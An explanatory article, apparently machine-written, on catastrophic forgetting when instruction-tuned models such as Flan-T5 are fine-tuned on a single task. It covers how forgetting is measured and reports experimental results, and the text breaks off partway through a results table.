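# Catastrophic forgetting when instruction-tuned models such as Flan-T5 are fine-tuned on one task

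## What do instruction tuning and task fine-tuning each do to a model?

Catastrophic forgetting is the large, fast loss of earlier abilities that can occur when a neural network is trained on something new. Psychologists described it around 1990 in small networks. It also affects instruction-tuned language models, which can carry out many tasks from a written request, such as translating a sentence or judging whether a film review is favourable. When a developer trains such a model further on one narrow task, the model usually improves at that task but may lose much of its skill at the others. Flan-T5, a family of models that Google released in 2022, is convenient for studying this because Google also published the model it started from and the data used to train it to follow instructions.

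### T5, the pretrained model

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its behaviour depends on its weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Pretraining sets these numbers by making the model predict large amounts of text. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) introduced T5, which has an encoder that turns the input text into vectors and a decoder that uses those vectors to write the output one token at a time. T5 was pretrained on C4, about 750 gigabytes of cleaned English web pages. Each training example drops 15% of the tokens from a passage and puts a marker in every gap, and T5 has to write out the missing pieces. For example, the procedure might remove "for inviting" and "last" from "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week".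 The correct output is then those words with their markers.

Raffel and colleagues also gave every later task the same form, with text as both input and output. A short prefix states the task, so the input "translate English to German: That is good." should produce "Das ist gut." For a classification task, the model writes the label as a word, such as "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral" for a pair of sentences. Even a similarity score between 1 and 5 becomes a string such as "2.6".

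Researchers previously trained an additional output layer for each task, as Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) describe in *The Flan Collection*. T5 instead uses the same weights and output vocabulary for all tasks, which makes a single general model possible. This sharing also means that no part of the architecture is reserved for one task, such as translation or summarising, and stays fixed while training changes the rest.

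### From T5 to Flan-T5

"T5" refers to several pretrained models, and their differences affect comparisons. According to T5X's *Models*, the checkpoint list of a Google training library, the original T5's pretraining included supervised tasks such as translation and question answering. A revised version, T5 1.1, was pretrained only on C4, a dataset of web text. Google then trained T5 1.1 for another 100,000 steps on continuing a text (language modelling), because a model trained only to fill gaps in text is poorly prepared to write whole answers. Flan-T5 starts from this "LM-adapted" version. Comparing Flan-T5 with the original T5 therefore means using a baseline that already had some task training.

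The next step is instruction tuning. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) trained a pretrained model with 137 billion parameters on more than 60 datasets phrased as instructions. The result, FLAN, did substantially better than the unmodified model on kinds of task it had not trained on. Bosma and Wei (2021) explain in *Introducing FLAN* that writing instructions for every example would have taken too many resources, so the team wrote templates that turn existing labelled data into requests like "Classify this movie review as positive or negative". To check that the model had learned to follow instructions in general, they kept whole clusters of similar tasks out of the training data. Tasks in the instruction-tuning data are called held-in, and those kept out are called held-out. But Bosma and Wei report that instruction tuning made their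 smaller models worse at unseen tasks, possibly because those models had too few parameters for so many tasks.

Flan-T5 applies the method to T5 with far more data, 1,836 tasks and about 15 million examples. It comes in five sizes, from roughly 80 million to 11 billion parameters, named Small, Base, Large, XL and XXL. Some of its training prompts are zero-shot, with an instruction and no examples, while others are few-shot, with two, three or five worked examples. Some of the training data uses chain of thought, where the target answer spells out the reasoning step by step. Many tasks also appear in reverse, with the model given an answer and trained to write the question.

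Longpre and colleagues measured each ingredient's contribution by retraining the 3-billion-parameter XL model without it. One of their held-out tests was MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects.

| Training mixture | MMLU, zero-shot | MMLU, few-shot | Chain-of-thought tasks, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Flan mixture | 50.3 | 52.4 | 35.8 |
| No few-shot prompts | 47.3 | 38.7 | 38.9 |
| No reversed tasks | 41.7 | 41.2 | 32.2 |
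| No chain-of-thought data | 47.5 | 46.9 | 28.8 |

Training without few-shot prompts lowered the few-shot score by almost 14 points, and training without chain-of-thought data lowered scores on the reasoning tasks by 7. These losses indicate how closely Flan-T5's abilities depend on the make-up of its training data, though they are not forgetting, because the models never saw the omitted data. MMLU scores kept rising roughly with the logarithm of the number of training tasks. Held-in scores peaked at around 200 tasks and then slipped, less so in the larger models, which suggests that tasks compete to some extent even when a model learns them all together.

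*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) introduced a similar model, T0. T0 also starts from LM-adapted T5, has 3 or 11 billion parameters, and was trained on many datasets that volunteers had rewritten as natural-language prompts. The larger version matched or beat GPT-3, which is about 16 times its size, on 9 of 11 held-out datasets.

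Flan-T5 is small and old by 2026 standards and would be a poor choice for a general assistant, but people still adapt it to narrow tasks and use it in research. In August 2026, Hugging Face's *Model Card for FLAN-T5 large*, the download page for the version with 0.8 billion parameters, showed 482,410 downloads in a month. It also listed 212 fine-tuned models and 231 adapters, which are small add-on sets of weights. The download count includes automated jobs, so the derived models are probably better evidence that people still train it.

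### Task fine-tuning

Task fine-tuning takes a finished model, here called the starting checkpoint, and trains it on examples of one target task. Each example pairs an input $x_i$ with a desired output $y_i$. With $N$ examples, training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the following loss small:

$$
L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\log p_\theta\left(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,\,y_{i,<t}\right)
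$$

Here $p_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x_i, y_{i,<t})$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct token at position $t$, given the input and the correct tokens before it. The loss is the average negative log-likelihood of the target data, so it falls as the correct outputs become more probable.

The loss is summed only over the target data. If the examples are film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", two sets of weights might classify them equally well and with equal confidence, though only one set still lets the model translate into Danish. Both sets have the same loss, so the loss does not favour the one that can translate. It also has no term that rewards damage to other tasks. Any protection for those tasks comes from outside the loss, mainly because training starts with a model that can already do them and changes its weights in small steps.

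Instruction tuning minimises the same kind of loss as task fine-tuning, but on nearly two thousand tasks instead of one. The training settings can be almost the same. Sanh and colleagues instruction-tuned T0 with a learning rate of 0.001 (the learning rate sets the size of each weight update), and Longpre and colleagues used the same rate to fine-tune Flan-T5 on single tasks.

Task fine-tuning can take more steps than instruction tuning. Based on the step counts in the file names on T5X's list, instruction tuning lasted 98,000 steps for Flan-T5 Small, 38,000 for XL and 14,000 for XXL, after 1.1 million steps of pretraining and language-model adaptation. Longpre and colleagues ran single-task fine-tuning for 100,000 steps, although they kept the checkpoint that did best on validation data. Steps are a rough measure because batches differ in size, but a developer who follows an ordinary recipe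 can easily give one task more updates than Flan-T5 XL received during instruction tuning.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*, trains far fewer parameters. It freezes each original weight matrix $W$, of size $d \times k$, and replaces it with $W + AB$, where $A$ has size $d \times r$, $B$ has size $r \times k$, and the rank $r$ is small. (Hu and colleagues swap the letters and write $BA$.) Training changes only $A$ and $B$. One of the two starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly like the starting checkpoint. For example, a 2,048 × 2,048 attention matrix in Flan-T5 XL has about 4.2 million weights, and with $r = 8$ LoRA trains 32,768 parameters instead. In tests on several models, including GPT-3, Hu and colleagues found that LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning on the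 target tasks, or better.

LoRA leaves the original weights intact, so removing the update $AB$ restores the starting checkpoint. But while $AB$ is in place, it is applied to every input, including those outside the target task. LoRA also uses the same loss as full fine-tuning. It restricts the form of the update, but experiments are needed to determine how much this reduces forgetting.

### Forgetting in earlier neural networks

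The problem is much older than language models. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on 17 addition facts involving the number one until it answered all of them correctly, then trained it on 17 facts involving two. After one round of the twos, it could no longer answer the ones. Performance collapsed even on 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets. In a second experiment, on lists of paired items, the network learned both lists when trained on them together but lost the first when trained on them in turn. It could therefore store both lists, and the order of training caused the forgetting. McCloskey and Cohen tried adding units, changing the learning rate and freezing some of the weights, but none of these solved the problem. In 1990 Roger Ratcliff found the same kind of loss in models of recognition memory, in large networks as well as small ones.

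French (1991) argued in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* that these networks forget because the knowledge they store overlaps. They spread each piece of knowledge over many weights, and each weight helps store many pieces, so learning a new piece disturbs the old ones. French observed that new information destroys old information unless the network keeps retraining on the old. Later researchers developed this retraining into a method called rehearsal, or replay, which mixes examples of earlier tasks into the new training data.

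Sharing weights among the inputs it has learned also lets a network generalise to new ones. A lookup table stores each entry separately, so adding one never erases another, but it returns nothing for an input it has not stored. Researchers call the resulting trade-off the stability–plasticity dilemma: a system needs enough plasticity to learn and enough stability to keep what it has learned. French's (1999) review, *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, described the challenge as keeping the advantages of distributed networks while avoiding the forgetting.

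It is unclear how much of this early work applies to a model like Flan-T5. McCloskey and Cohen's network had been trained only on addition facts. In 1993, Ken McRae and Phil Hetherington showed that a network already trained on material from a well-structured domain could learn new items with much less interference, and T5's pretraining is prior training on a very large scale. The early results show that gradient training on new data alone can erase old knowledge, but they give little indication of how much a large pretrained model will lose.

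### Two meanings of "worse than the base"

A task-tuned Flan-T5 is trained in three stages. Training on text prediction produces the pretrained model, LM-adapted T5. Instruction tuning turns that into Flan-T5, and task fine-tuning turns Flan-T5 into a model specialized for one task. A developer could also skip instruction tuning and fine-tune T5 directly on the target task.

People who report that a fine-tuned model came out "worse than the base" may have either earlier model in mind. Many developers use "base model" for whatever checkpoint they fine-tuned, which here is Flan-T5. Others reserve it for a model without instruction tuning, as in releases that come in a "Base" and an "Instruct" version, and then it means T5. (Flan-T5 Base, confusingly, is just the second-smallest Flan-T5.) The two complaints call for different comparisons:

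| Complaint | Compare the task-tuned Flan-T5 with | If it scores lower |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than the starting checkpoint | Flan-T5 before task fine-tuning | Task fine-tuning did harm |
| Worse than the pretrained model given the same task data | T5 fine-tuned on the same examples | T5 was the better model to start from |

Flan-T5 can get worse at other tasks when it is fine-tuned and still be a better starting point than T5. Suppose fine-tuning raises Flan-T5's score on a target task from 60 to 85 but lowers its score on a set of other tasks from 50 to 30, while T5, fine-tuned on the same examples, reaches 80 and 10. Flan-T5 has lost 20 points on the other tasks, but it still beats the fine-tuned T5 on both scores, so switching to T5 would be the wrong response. A developer who needs the other tasks should look for a less damaging way to fine-tune Flan-T5, or use it without fine-tuning.

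Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned T5 and Flan-T5 on single tasks and found that Flan-T5 was the better starting point. They tested each model only on its target task, so their results don't show how fine-tuning affected Flan-T5's other abilities.

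## How is forgetting measured?

Measuring forgetting takes at least two tests of the same ability, one before task fine-tuning and one after. The simplest measure is the plain drop in score on a task $j$ other than the target task:

$$
D_j = a_j^{\text{start}} - a_j^{\text{after}}
$$

Here $a_j^{\text{start}}$ is the accuracy of the starting checkpoint and $a_j^{\text{after}}$ is that of the fine-tuned model. For example, Reynolds (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Mathematical Reasoning Finetuning through Mixed Training*, trained Flan-T5-Base on algebra and tested whether it could still tell if one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Accuracy fell 64.5 points, from 81.0% to 16.5%.

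Some researchers divide the drop by the starting score, so that they can compare tasks with different starting levels. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, trained models on $N = 5$ tasks in a row and computed, for each benchmark,

$$
FG = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{N}\frac{R_0 - R_m}{R_0}\times 100\%
$$

where $R_0$ is the starting score and $R_m$ the score after the $m$-th task. $FG$ averages over every stage of training, so it can be much smaller than the damage to the final model. In their tests mT0-3.7B, a multilingual relative of T0, fell from 31.0% to 20.1% on the exam benchmark MMLU. That is a relative loss of 35%, but the reported $FG$ is only 20%.

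### Correcting for guesses

A model that guesses among three labels gets about a third of its answers right, so a raw accuracy of 33% can mean no ability at all. The usual correction rescales accuracy $a$ by the chance level $c$:

$$
a_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{a - c}{1 - c}
$$

After correction for chance, perfect accuracy scores 1 and pure guessing scores 0. On a three-way task, Flan-T5-Base's fall from 81.0% to 16.5% becomes a fall from 0.72 to −0.25. By this measure the model kept none of its skill, although its raw accuracy was still about a fifth of the original. The negative score means that it did worse than guessing, which ignorance alone doesn't explain.

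Correcting for chance makes the biggest difference when the starting score is low. Luo and colleagues report that LLaMA-7B, a pretrained model, fell from 37.3% to 24.1% on MMLU, where each question has four options and guessing scores about 25%. Raw accuracy fell by 35% in relative terms, but the chance-corrected score fell from 0.16 to −0.01, so the model lost all of its above-chance accuracy.

The right value of $c$ depends on the test. If 70% of the examples have the same label, a model that always gives that label scores 70%, so 70% is a better baseline than the score expected from guessing each label with equal probability. For questions with free-text answers, $c$ is close to zero and the correction changes little.

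### Several tasks in a row

When a model learns $T$ tasks one after another, researchers need a way to combine many before-and-after comparisons. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, proposed testing the model on all $T$ tasks after each stage of training. The results form a matrix in which $R_{i,j}$ is the accuracy on task $j$ just after the model has finished training on task $i$. Their measure of forgetting is backward transfer:

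$$
\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\right)
$$

Each term is the model's final accuracy on task $i$ minus its accuracy right after learning that task. Negative values mean forgetting, and positive values mean that later training helped with earlier tasks.

Suppose a developer trains an instruction-tuned model on film reviews, then on entailment, then on algebra, with these invented accuracies in percent:

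| | Film reviews | Entailment | Algebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 80 | 70 | 5 |
| After training on film reviews | 95 | 55 | 4 |
| After training on entailment | 75 | 90 | 3 |
| After training on algebra | 65 | 60 | 40 |

The final model scores 65 on reviews, down from 95, and 60 on entailment, down from 90. Backward transfer is therefore

$$
\text{BWT} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(65-95)+(60-90)\right] = -30
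$$

The model's scores fell by only 15 points on reviews and 10 on entailment relative to the starting checkpoint, or 12.5 on average. The model gained the other 17.5 points during the training sequence and then lost them. A BWT of −30 therefore does not show that the model ended up 30 points worse than when it started.

Results from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato show how much the peak matters. They trained a plain network on 20 tasks, each with handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. With one pass over the data, BWT was −8 points and the final average accuracy was 53%. With five passes, BWT was −40 points and the final average was 43%. These figures imply that accuracy right after learning each task averaged about 61% with one pass and 81% with five. So roughly two thirds of the increase in forgetting came from learning each task better initially.

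Backward transfer also leaves out some losses entirely. In the invented example, training on film reviews cut entailment from 70 to 55 before the model had seen any entailment data. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato count such effects as forward transfer, the change in accuracy on a task just before its training begins. They compare with a randomly initialised network, but for an instruction-tuned model the starting checkpoint is the sensible comparison. Forward transfer is then

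$$
\text{FWT} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(55-70)+(3-5)\right] = -8.5
$$

This number matters for a model like Flan-T5, which is meant to handle tasks it was not trained on. Neither measure would show a loss of translation ability, because the matrix has no column for translation.

With a single target task, $T = 1$ and BWT is undefined. Treating instruction tuning as the first task and fine-tuning as the second makes BWT equal to $-D$, the plain drop with its sign reversed.

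Forgetting is also hard to compare across tasks because their scores often have different units. Scialom, Chakrabarty and Muresan (2022), in *Fine-tuned Language Models are Continual Learners*, taught T0 eight new writing tasks, including haiku and simplified text, and needed a different metric for several of them. They divided each score $s_n$ by an upper bound $UB_n$, the score the model reaches when trained on task $n$ alone. A ratio of 1 means the model does as well as a specialist, and a ratio that falls after the model has learned the task indicates forgetting.

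These ratios can be misleadingly high because even poor answers get substantial scores on many text metrics. Luo and colleagues tested LLaMA-7B on writing sympathetic replies, using BERTScore, which rates how similar a text is to a reference answer. The model scored 44.3 before training and 49.5 after, so it started at 89% of its trained score. A ratio of 0.9 on such a task could therefore mean that the model has forgotten all it learned. Reporting the starting score alongside the ratio lets readers see this.

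### Drift in the output distribution

Fine-tuning can also change a model's probabilities without changing any test score. Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, measured forgetting as cross-entropy against the starting checkpoint's own predictions. On a reference text $x$ with $n$ tokens, this is

$$
L_f(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_\theta\left(\hat{y}_t \mid x_{<t}\right)
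$$

where $\hat{y}_t$ is the token that the starting checkpoint predicts at position $t$. The measure needs no labelled answers. It is above zero even before fine-tuning, because the starting checkpoint is rarely certain of its own predictions. A close relative, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares the two full distributions and does start at zero:

$$
D_{\text{KL}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\sum_{v} p_0\left(v\mid x_{<t}\right)\log\frac{p_0\left(v\mid x_{<t}\right)}{p_\theta\left(v\mid x_{<t}\right)}
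$$

Here $p_0$ is the starting checkpoint's distribution and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. Suppose the correct answer is "yes", the starting checkpoint gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1, and fine-tuning changes these to 0.6 and 0.4. The top answer is still "yes", so accuracy stays the same, but the cross-entropy rises from 0.11 to 0.51 and the KL divergence from 0 to 0.23.

Kalajdzievski argues that drift reveals changes that benchmark scores don't show. He fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat, an instruction-tuned model, for 200 steps on a general instruction dataset. Its accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions, fell only slightly, from 54.1% to 52.0%, but it answered 32.8% of the questions differently from the original model.

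Not all of those changes are forgetting, since some replaced one wrong answer with another and some corrected a mistake. Based on the accuracies, answers that went from right to wrong outnumber those that went from wrong to right by 2.1 points. Together the two groups can't exceed 32.8%, so the model lost at most about 17.5% of the answers. Drift in general also rises when a model improves, and a KL divergence of 0.23 does not show which tasks have suffered. It works best as a quick warning that a model has changed, followed by a check of task scores.

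### Losses that averages hide

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly before fine-tuning and 60 after. The plain drop is zero. The individual answers might look like this:

| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 45 | 15 |
| Wrong before | 15 | 25 |

A model can lose a quarter of its correct answers and gain as many new ones without any change in its overall accuracy. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts changes question by question, because remembering one US president does not make up for forgetting another. Its raw forgetting score, $F$, is the share of questions that go from right to wrong. Its backward transfer score, $BT$, is the share that go from wrong to right. Unlike Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's BWT, $BT$ counts only gains.

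Guessing creates some of these flips. To estimate how many, Harmon and colleagues assume that on each question a model either knows the answer or picks one of $k$ options at random. Random picks are wrong $k-1$ times for every time they are right, so a model with accuracy $a$ has a share $(1-a)/(k-1)$ of lucky guesses. A lucky guess turns into an apparent loss if the model gets the question wrong the second time. If the two rounds of guessing are independent, the expected share of such flips is

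$$
F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{\left(1-a^{\text{pre}}\right)\left(1-a^{\text{post}}\right)}{k-1}
$$

and chance-corrected forgetting is $F_{\text{true}} = \max(F - F_{\text{chance}},\,0)$. In the example with 100 questions and four options each, $F_{\text{chance}} = 0.4 \times 0.4 / 3 = 0.053$. About 5 of the 15 losses are then what guessing would produce, and about 10 remain. (Harmon and colleagues illustrate the method with a drop from 80% to 70% on four options and give a corrected loss of about 6%, but their formula yields 8%.)

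They also report the most a model could have lost, its chance-corrected accuracy before training, which is 0.47 here. Forgetting was around a fifth of this maximum. Chance is expected to produce as many gains as losses, so correcting for it doesn't affect the net change in accuracy. The correction may subtract too much when a model tends to repeat the same guess, since a repeated guess doesn't change from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

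Harmon and colleagues applied this to nearly 30 pairs of models and about 100 sub-benchmarks. They call forgetting low below 10% of questions, moderate from 10% to 20% and high above that. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), an earlier version of the same paper, tabulate the results in full. These are some of the overall figures, after correction for chance:

| Starting checkpoint | Model after further training | Type of training | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
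|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | More pretraining, on code | 7.6% | 6.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Instruction tuning | 8.2% | 11.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Instruction tuning | 10.8% | 11.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | s1.1 7B | A little reasoning data | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | OpenThinker3 7B | Much reasoning data, several domains | 8.4% | 9.7% |
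| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | Much reasoning data, code only | 17.7% | 6.7% |

Average accuracy fell by only about 1.4 points for Qwen2.5-Coder and rose for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but both models lost several times more correct answers than a 1.4-point drop would imply. Larger models generally forgot less. After training on the small s1.1 reasoning dataset, the 7-billion-parameter model forgot the answers to 7.7% of the questions, compared with 3.9% for the 32-billion-parameter model. Losses also varied by subject, reaching 25.3% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in a "culture" category, though that category contains just two tests, on sports and film recommendations.

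The tables list OpenMath2, a mathematics model, among those trained from an instruction-tuned checkpoint, and give its loss as 28.8%. But the maximum possible losses listed beside it are identical to those of the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B. The 28.8% was therefore probably measured against the pretrained model, which makes it weak evidence about forgetting in an instruction-tuned one.

Harmon and colleagues conclude that ordinary post-training causes much less forgetting than the continual learning literature would suggest. Their results are good evidence about the models that companies and research groups release, most of which are trained on large and fairly varied datasets, but weaker evidence about a small model trained on one classification task. The closest case in the table, the code-only model, has the largest loss.

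### How the scoring rule changes the result

All these measures depend on what counts as a right answer. Suppose a developer has fine-tuned Flan-T5 on film reviews and then asks it whether one sentence entails another. The correct answer is "entailment", and the model gives these probabilities to possible outputs:

| Output | Probability |
|---|---|
| positive | 0.970 |
| entailment | 0.020 |
| neutral | 0.006 |
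| contradiction | 0.004 |

With exact match, the test lets the model write its answer and compares the text with the correct label. The model writes "positive" and scores zero. The alternative is to compute the probability of each allowed label and take the highest:

$$
\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c \in C}\ \sum_{t}\log p_\theta\left(c_t \mid x,\, c_{<t}\right)
$$

The set $C$ contains only the three entailment labels, so "positive" is not in the running and the model gets the question right.

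Exact match is closer to what a user would experience, because "positive" is a useless answer to a question about entailment. Ranking the labels by probability is a better test of whether the model can still tell the cases apart. But ranking can mislead, because labels with more tokens tend to have lower total probability, and a model may favour one label whatever the input. A large drop under exact match and a small one under ranking suggests that the model has mostly lost the answer format.

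When models give longer answers, the program that extracts the final answer from the text becomes a third source of error. Harmon and colleagues asked models to end with a line such as "Answer: B", and found that extra punctuation or a lowercase letter could make the standard extraction tools fail. Some models trained on code put their answers inside Python programs. Others, when the options were numbers, gave the number instead of the requested letter. The researchers therefore also had a language model judge the answers. The results also depended on the prompt. Code models seemed to have forgotten a great deal when tested with chat-style prompts, but much less when given worked examples that showed the format.

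Many papers average results from different scoring methods. *HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores models on 12 general benchmarks by how they rank candidate answers, and on three mathematics and programming benchmarks by the text they generate. It reports the mean over all 15 as a share of the starting checkpoint's mean. The result is easy to compare across models, but a model that can no longer write usable answers would lose points on only three of the 15 benchmarks. A model that has forgotten everything would also still score about 25% by chance on a four-option test.

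### What a sound test includes

An instruction-tuned model has more than one kind of ability to lose, and each needs its own test:

- **Held-in and held-out tasks.** Scialom and colleagues tested T0 on the 50 datasets from its instruction tuning and on 12 that it had never trained on. Held-in scores alone could stay high while the model loses its ability to handle new instructions.
- **Few-shot as well as zero-shot prompts.** Flan-T5 trained on both. Worked examples also show the model which format to use, so a model that fails without them and succeeds with them has lost less than its zero-shot score suggests.
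- **Instruction-following checks.** These are requests such as "answer in one word" or "reply in French", which a simple program can verify. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) built a broader test suite, CapTrack, and found that forgetting goes beyond knowledge, with marked changes in robustness and in models' default behaviour.
- **The starting checkpoint, scored with the same prompts and the same code.** A published score for Flan-T5 may come from different prompts, and the difference could easily pass for forgetting.

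The test also needs enough questions and enough runs. If shares $F$ and $B$ of $N$ questions flip from right to wrong and from wrong to right, the standard error of the net change is

$$
\sqrt{\frac{F + B - (F-B)^2}{N}}
$$

In the example with 15 losses and 15 gains among 100 questions, the standard error of the change in accuracy is 5.5 percentage points, so a drop of 5 points would be weak evidence of forgetting. With 10,000 questions and the same proportions of losses and gains, the standard error is about half a point.

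Adding test questions does not show how much forgetting varies between training runs, however. A second fine-tuning run, with the data in another order, may damage different abilities. Harmon and colleagues ran every test with at least three random seeds, but they tested finished models, so the seeds capture randomness in the answers and not in the training. Reynolds used 9,815 entailment questions and a single training run for each setting. Sampling error can't account for a drop of 64.5 points on that many questions, but one run cannot show how much the drop would vary if he repeated the training.

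## How much do Flan-T5 and similar models lose?

Flan-T5 can lose nearly its whole score on a test of general ability when it is fine-tuned on one narrow task. Fu, Peng and colleagues (2023) deliberately accepted such a loss in *Specializing Smaller Language Models towards Multi-Step Reasoning*. They hypothesized that a model with fewer than 10 billion parameters has too little capacity to do many tasks well, so it might become much better at one kind of problem if they let it get worse at the others.

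### Flan-T5 after training on mathematics

The target task was GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. A larger OpenAI model wrote 40 step-by-step solutions to each of about 7,000 questions, and Fu and colleagues kept the ones that reached the right answer, about 130,000 in all. They then trained Flan-T5 to match the larger model's probabilities for each token of these solutions. To measure general ability they used BIG-Bench Hard, 26 sets of difficult questions on subjects such as dates and causes. Each model answered these questions in two ways, directly and with chain of thought. The scores are percentages before and after training:

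| Flan-T5 size | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard, direct answers | BIG-Bench Hard, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (250 million) | 3.0 → 13.4 | 24.2 → 3.1 | 25.9 → 0.1 |
| Large (760 million) | 6.9 → 20.2 | 30.3 → 6.5 | 30.9 → 0.3 |
| XL (3 billion) | 13.5 → 22.4 | 39.9 → 3.2 | 35.8 → 0.0 |
| XXL (11 billion) | 16.1 → 27.1 | 47.4 → 19.6 | 41.8 → 0.0 |

Every Flan-T5 size gained 9 to 13 points on GSM8K but lost nearly all of its chain-of-thought score on BIG-Bench Hard. When the models answered directly, XXL kept about 40% of its score and the smaller models kept 8% to 21%.

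A score of 3% is much worse than guessing, because most BIG-Bench Hard tasks offer a few options to choose from. *The CoT Collection* (Kim, Joo and colleagues, 2023) tested the 3-billion-parameter LM-adapted T5, the pretrained model behind Flan-T5 XL, on the same benchmark. It scored 27% when the most probable of the listed options counted as its answer. The specialized XL model must therefore have often written something that was not a valid answer. Its score shows that it had become useless on these tasks, but not how much reasoning skill it had lost. The result for Flan-T5 Base, the smallest model, is also hard to interpret, because it started at 24%, about what guessing would give. It may have had little to lose on these tasks except the habit of giving a valid answer.

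Scores on similar tasks mostly rose. On three other collections of school arithmetic problems, the three smaller models improved by 6 to 26 points. XXL gained 11 points on one collection and 1 on another, but on the third, SVAMP, it fell from 39.7% to 35.6%. That test has only 500 questions, so some of the drop could be noise.

Reynolds fine-tuned Flan-T5-Base on an even narrower task, solving linear equations with one unknown, such as "Solve 24 = 1601c − 1605c for c." After three passes through 392,702 equations, the model's accuracy on 10,000 unseen equations rose from 3.1% to 12.0%, while its accuracy on MultiNLI, the entailment test, fell from 81.0% to 16.5%.

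Reynolds attributes the small gain to the model's limited capacity, because Flan-T5-Large reached 90.8% on the same kind of equation. But the larger model had trained on about 2 million equations, five times as many as the smaller one, so the extra data could explain part of the difference. He gives no entailment score for Flan-T5-Large.

He also ran the experiment in reverse, training Flan-T5-Base only on entailment. Its entailment accuracy rose from 81.0% to 86.9%, and its accuracy on equations fell from 3.1% to 1.6%. He takes this as evidence that forgetting works in both directions. The drop on equations is probably real, since it amounts to about 150 fewer correct answers out of 10,000, but the model solved so few equations to begin with that it had little skill to lose.

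Reynolds's experiment is also limited to one model size, one random seed and one retained task, so the results don't show what happened to translation or summarising, for example. His test prompt was unusually bare. It consisted of "mnli premise:" and a sentence, then "hypothesis:" and another sentence, with no question and no list of the three possible labels. A model that has just been fine-tuned only on equations might do better with a full instruction, which Reynolds did not try. The result is still credible because Fu and colleagues found losses of similar severity with different training data, a different test and four model sizes. The loss did not occur when Reynolds mixed entailment examples into the training data.

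### How quickly the losses appear

Fu and colleagues saved a checkpoint after every 10,000 training examples. At the first checkpoint, Flan-T5 XL already scored zero on BIG-Bench Hard with chain of thought, and its score with direct answers had dropped from about 30% to about 10% on their validation data. Flan-T5 Base had reached the same state by 20,000 examples. Mathematics scores improved much more slowly, and XL's levelled off only after about 90,000 examples. Stopping early would have been a poor remedy in this case, because most of the forgetting happened before most of the improvement in mathematics.

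In Reynolds's experiment, entailment accuracy fell below 40% within the first 1,000 of about 4,600 steps. (According to his abstract, the whole 64.5-point drop happened in those 1,000 steps, but the curve he describes reaches 16.5% only later.) At 256 examples per step, the model had seen up to 256,000 equations by then, far more data than Fu and colleagues needed to eliminate the chain-of-thought score. But Reynolds tested only every 500 steps, so much of the loss could have come earlier.

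The format of the training prompts also affected what XL lost, even on GSM8K itself. Fu and colleagues trained one version on prompts that contained worked examples, and it improved at GSM8K questions both with and without worked examples in the prompt. Another version, trained on the questions alone, improved in zero-shot accuracy but gradually lost the ability to use worked examples. Task fine-tuning data usually consist of plain inputs and outputs, so a developer who tests only zero-shot accuracy on the target task would see steady improvement and miss this loss.

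Fu and colleagues recommend mixing prompts with and without worked examples, as they did for the models in the table. The mixture did not prevent those models' chain-of-thought scores on BIG-Bench Hard from falling. It seems to preserve a way of using the prompt on the target task, but not on other tasks.

### Size, architecture and earlier instruction tuning

Luo and colleagues compared a wider range of models. They trained each one on five writing tasks in a fixed order: simplifying text, replying sympathetically, writing a question that a passage answers, explaining how two sentences relate, and writing headlines under constraints. They then tested abilities that none of these tasks taught. Two of the model families, mT0 and BLOOMZ, had already been instruction-tuned on similar multilingual data. mT0 is an encoder-decoder like Flan-T5, while BLOOMZ has only a decoder. Two pairs of models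 differ in instruction tuning. BLOOM is the pretrained version of BLOOMZ, and Alpaca is LLaMA after training on 52,000 machine-written instructions.

| Model | Instruction-tuned | MMLU | Reading comprehension | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mT0 1.2B | Yes | 26.8 → 22.5 | 35.1 → 29.5 | 45.4 → 40.2 |
| mT0 3.7B | Yes | 31.0 → 20.1 | 41.1 → 30.5 | 48.6 → 38.4 |
| BLOOMZ 1.1B | Yes | 27.2 → 23.8 | 36.8 → 27.3 | 47.4 → 42.0 |
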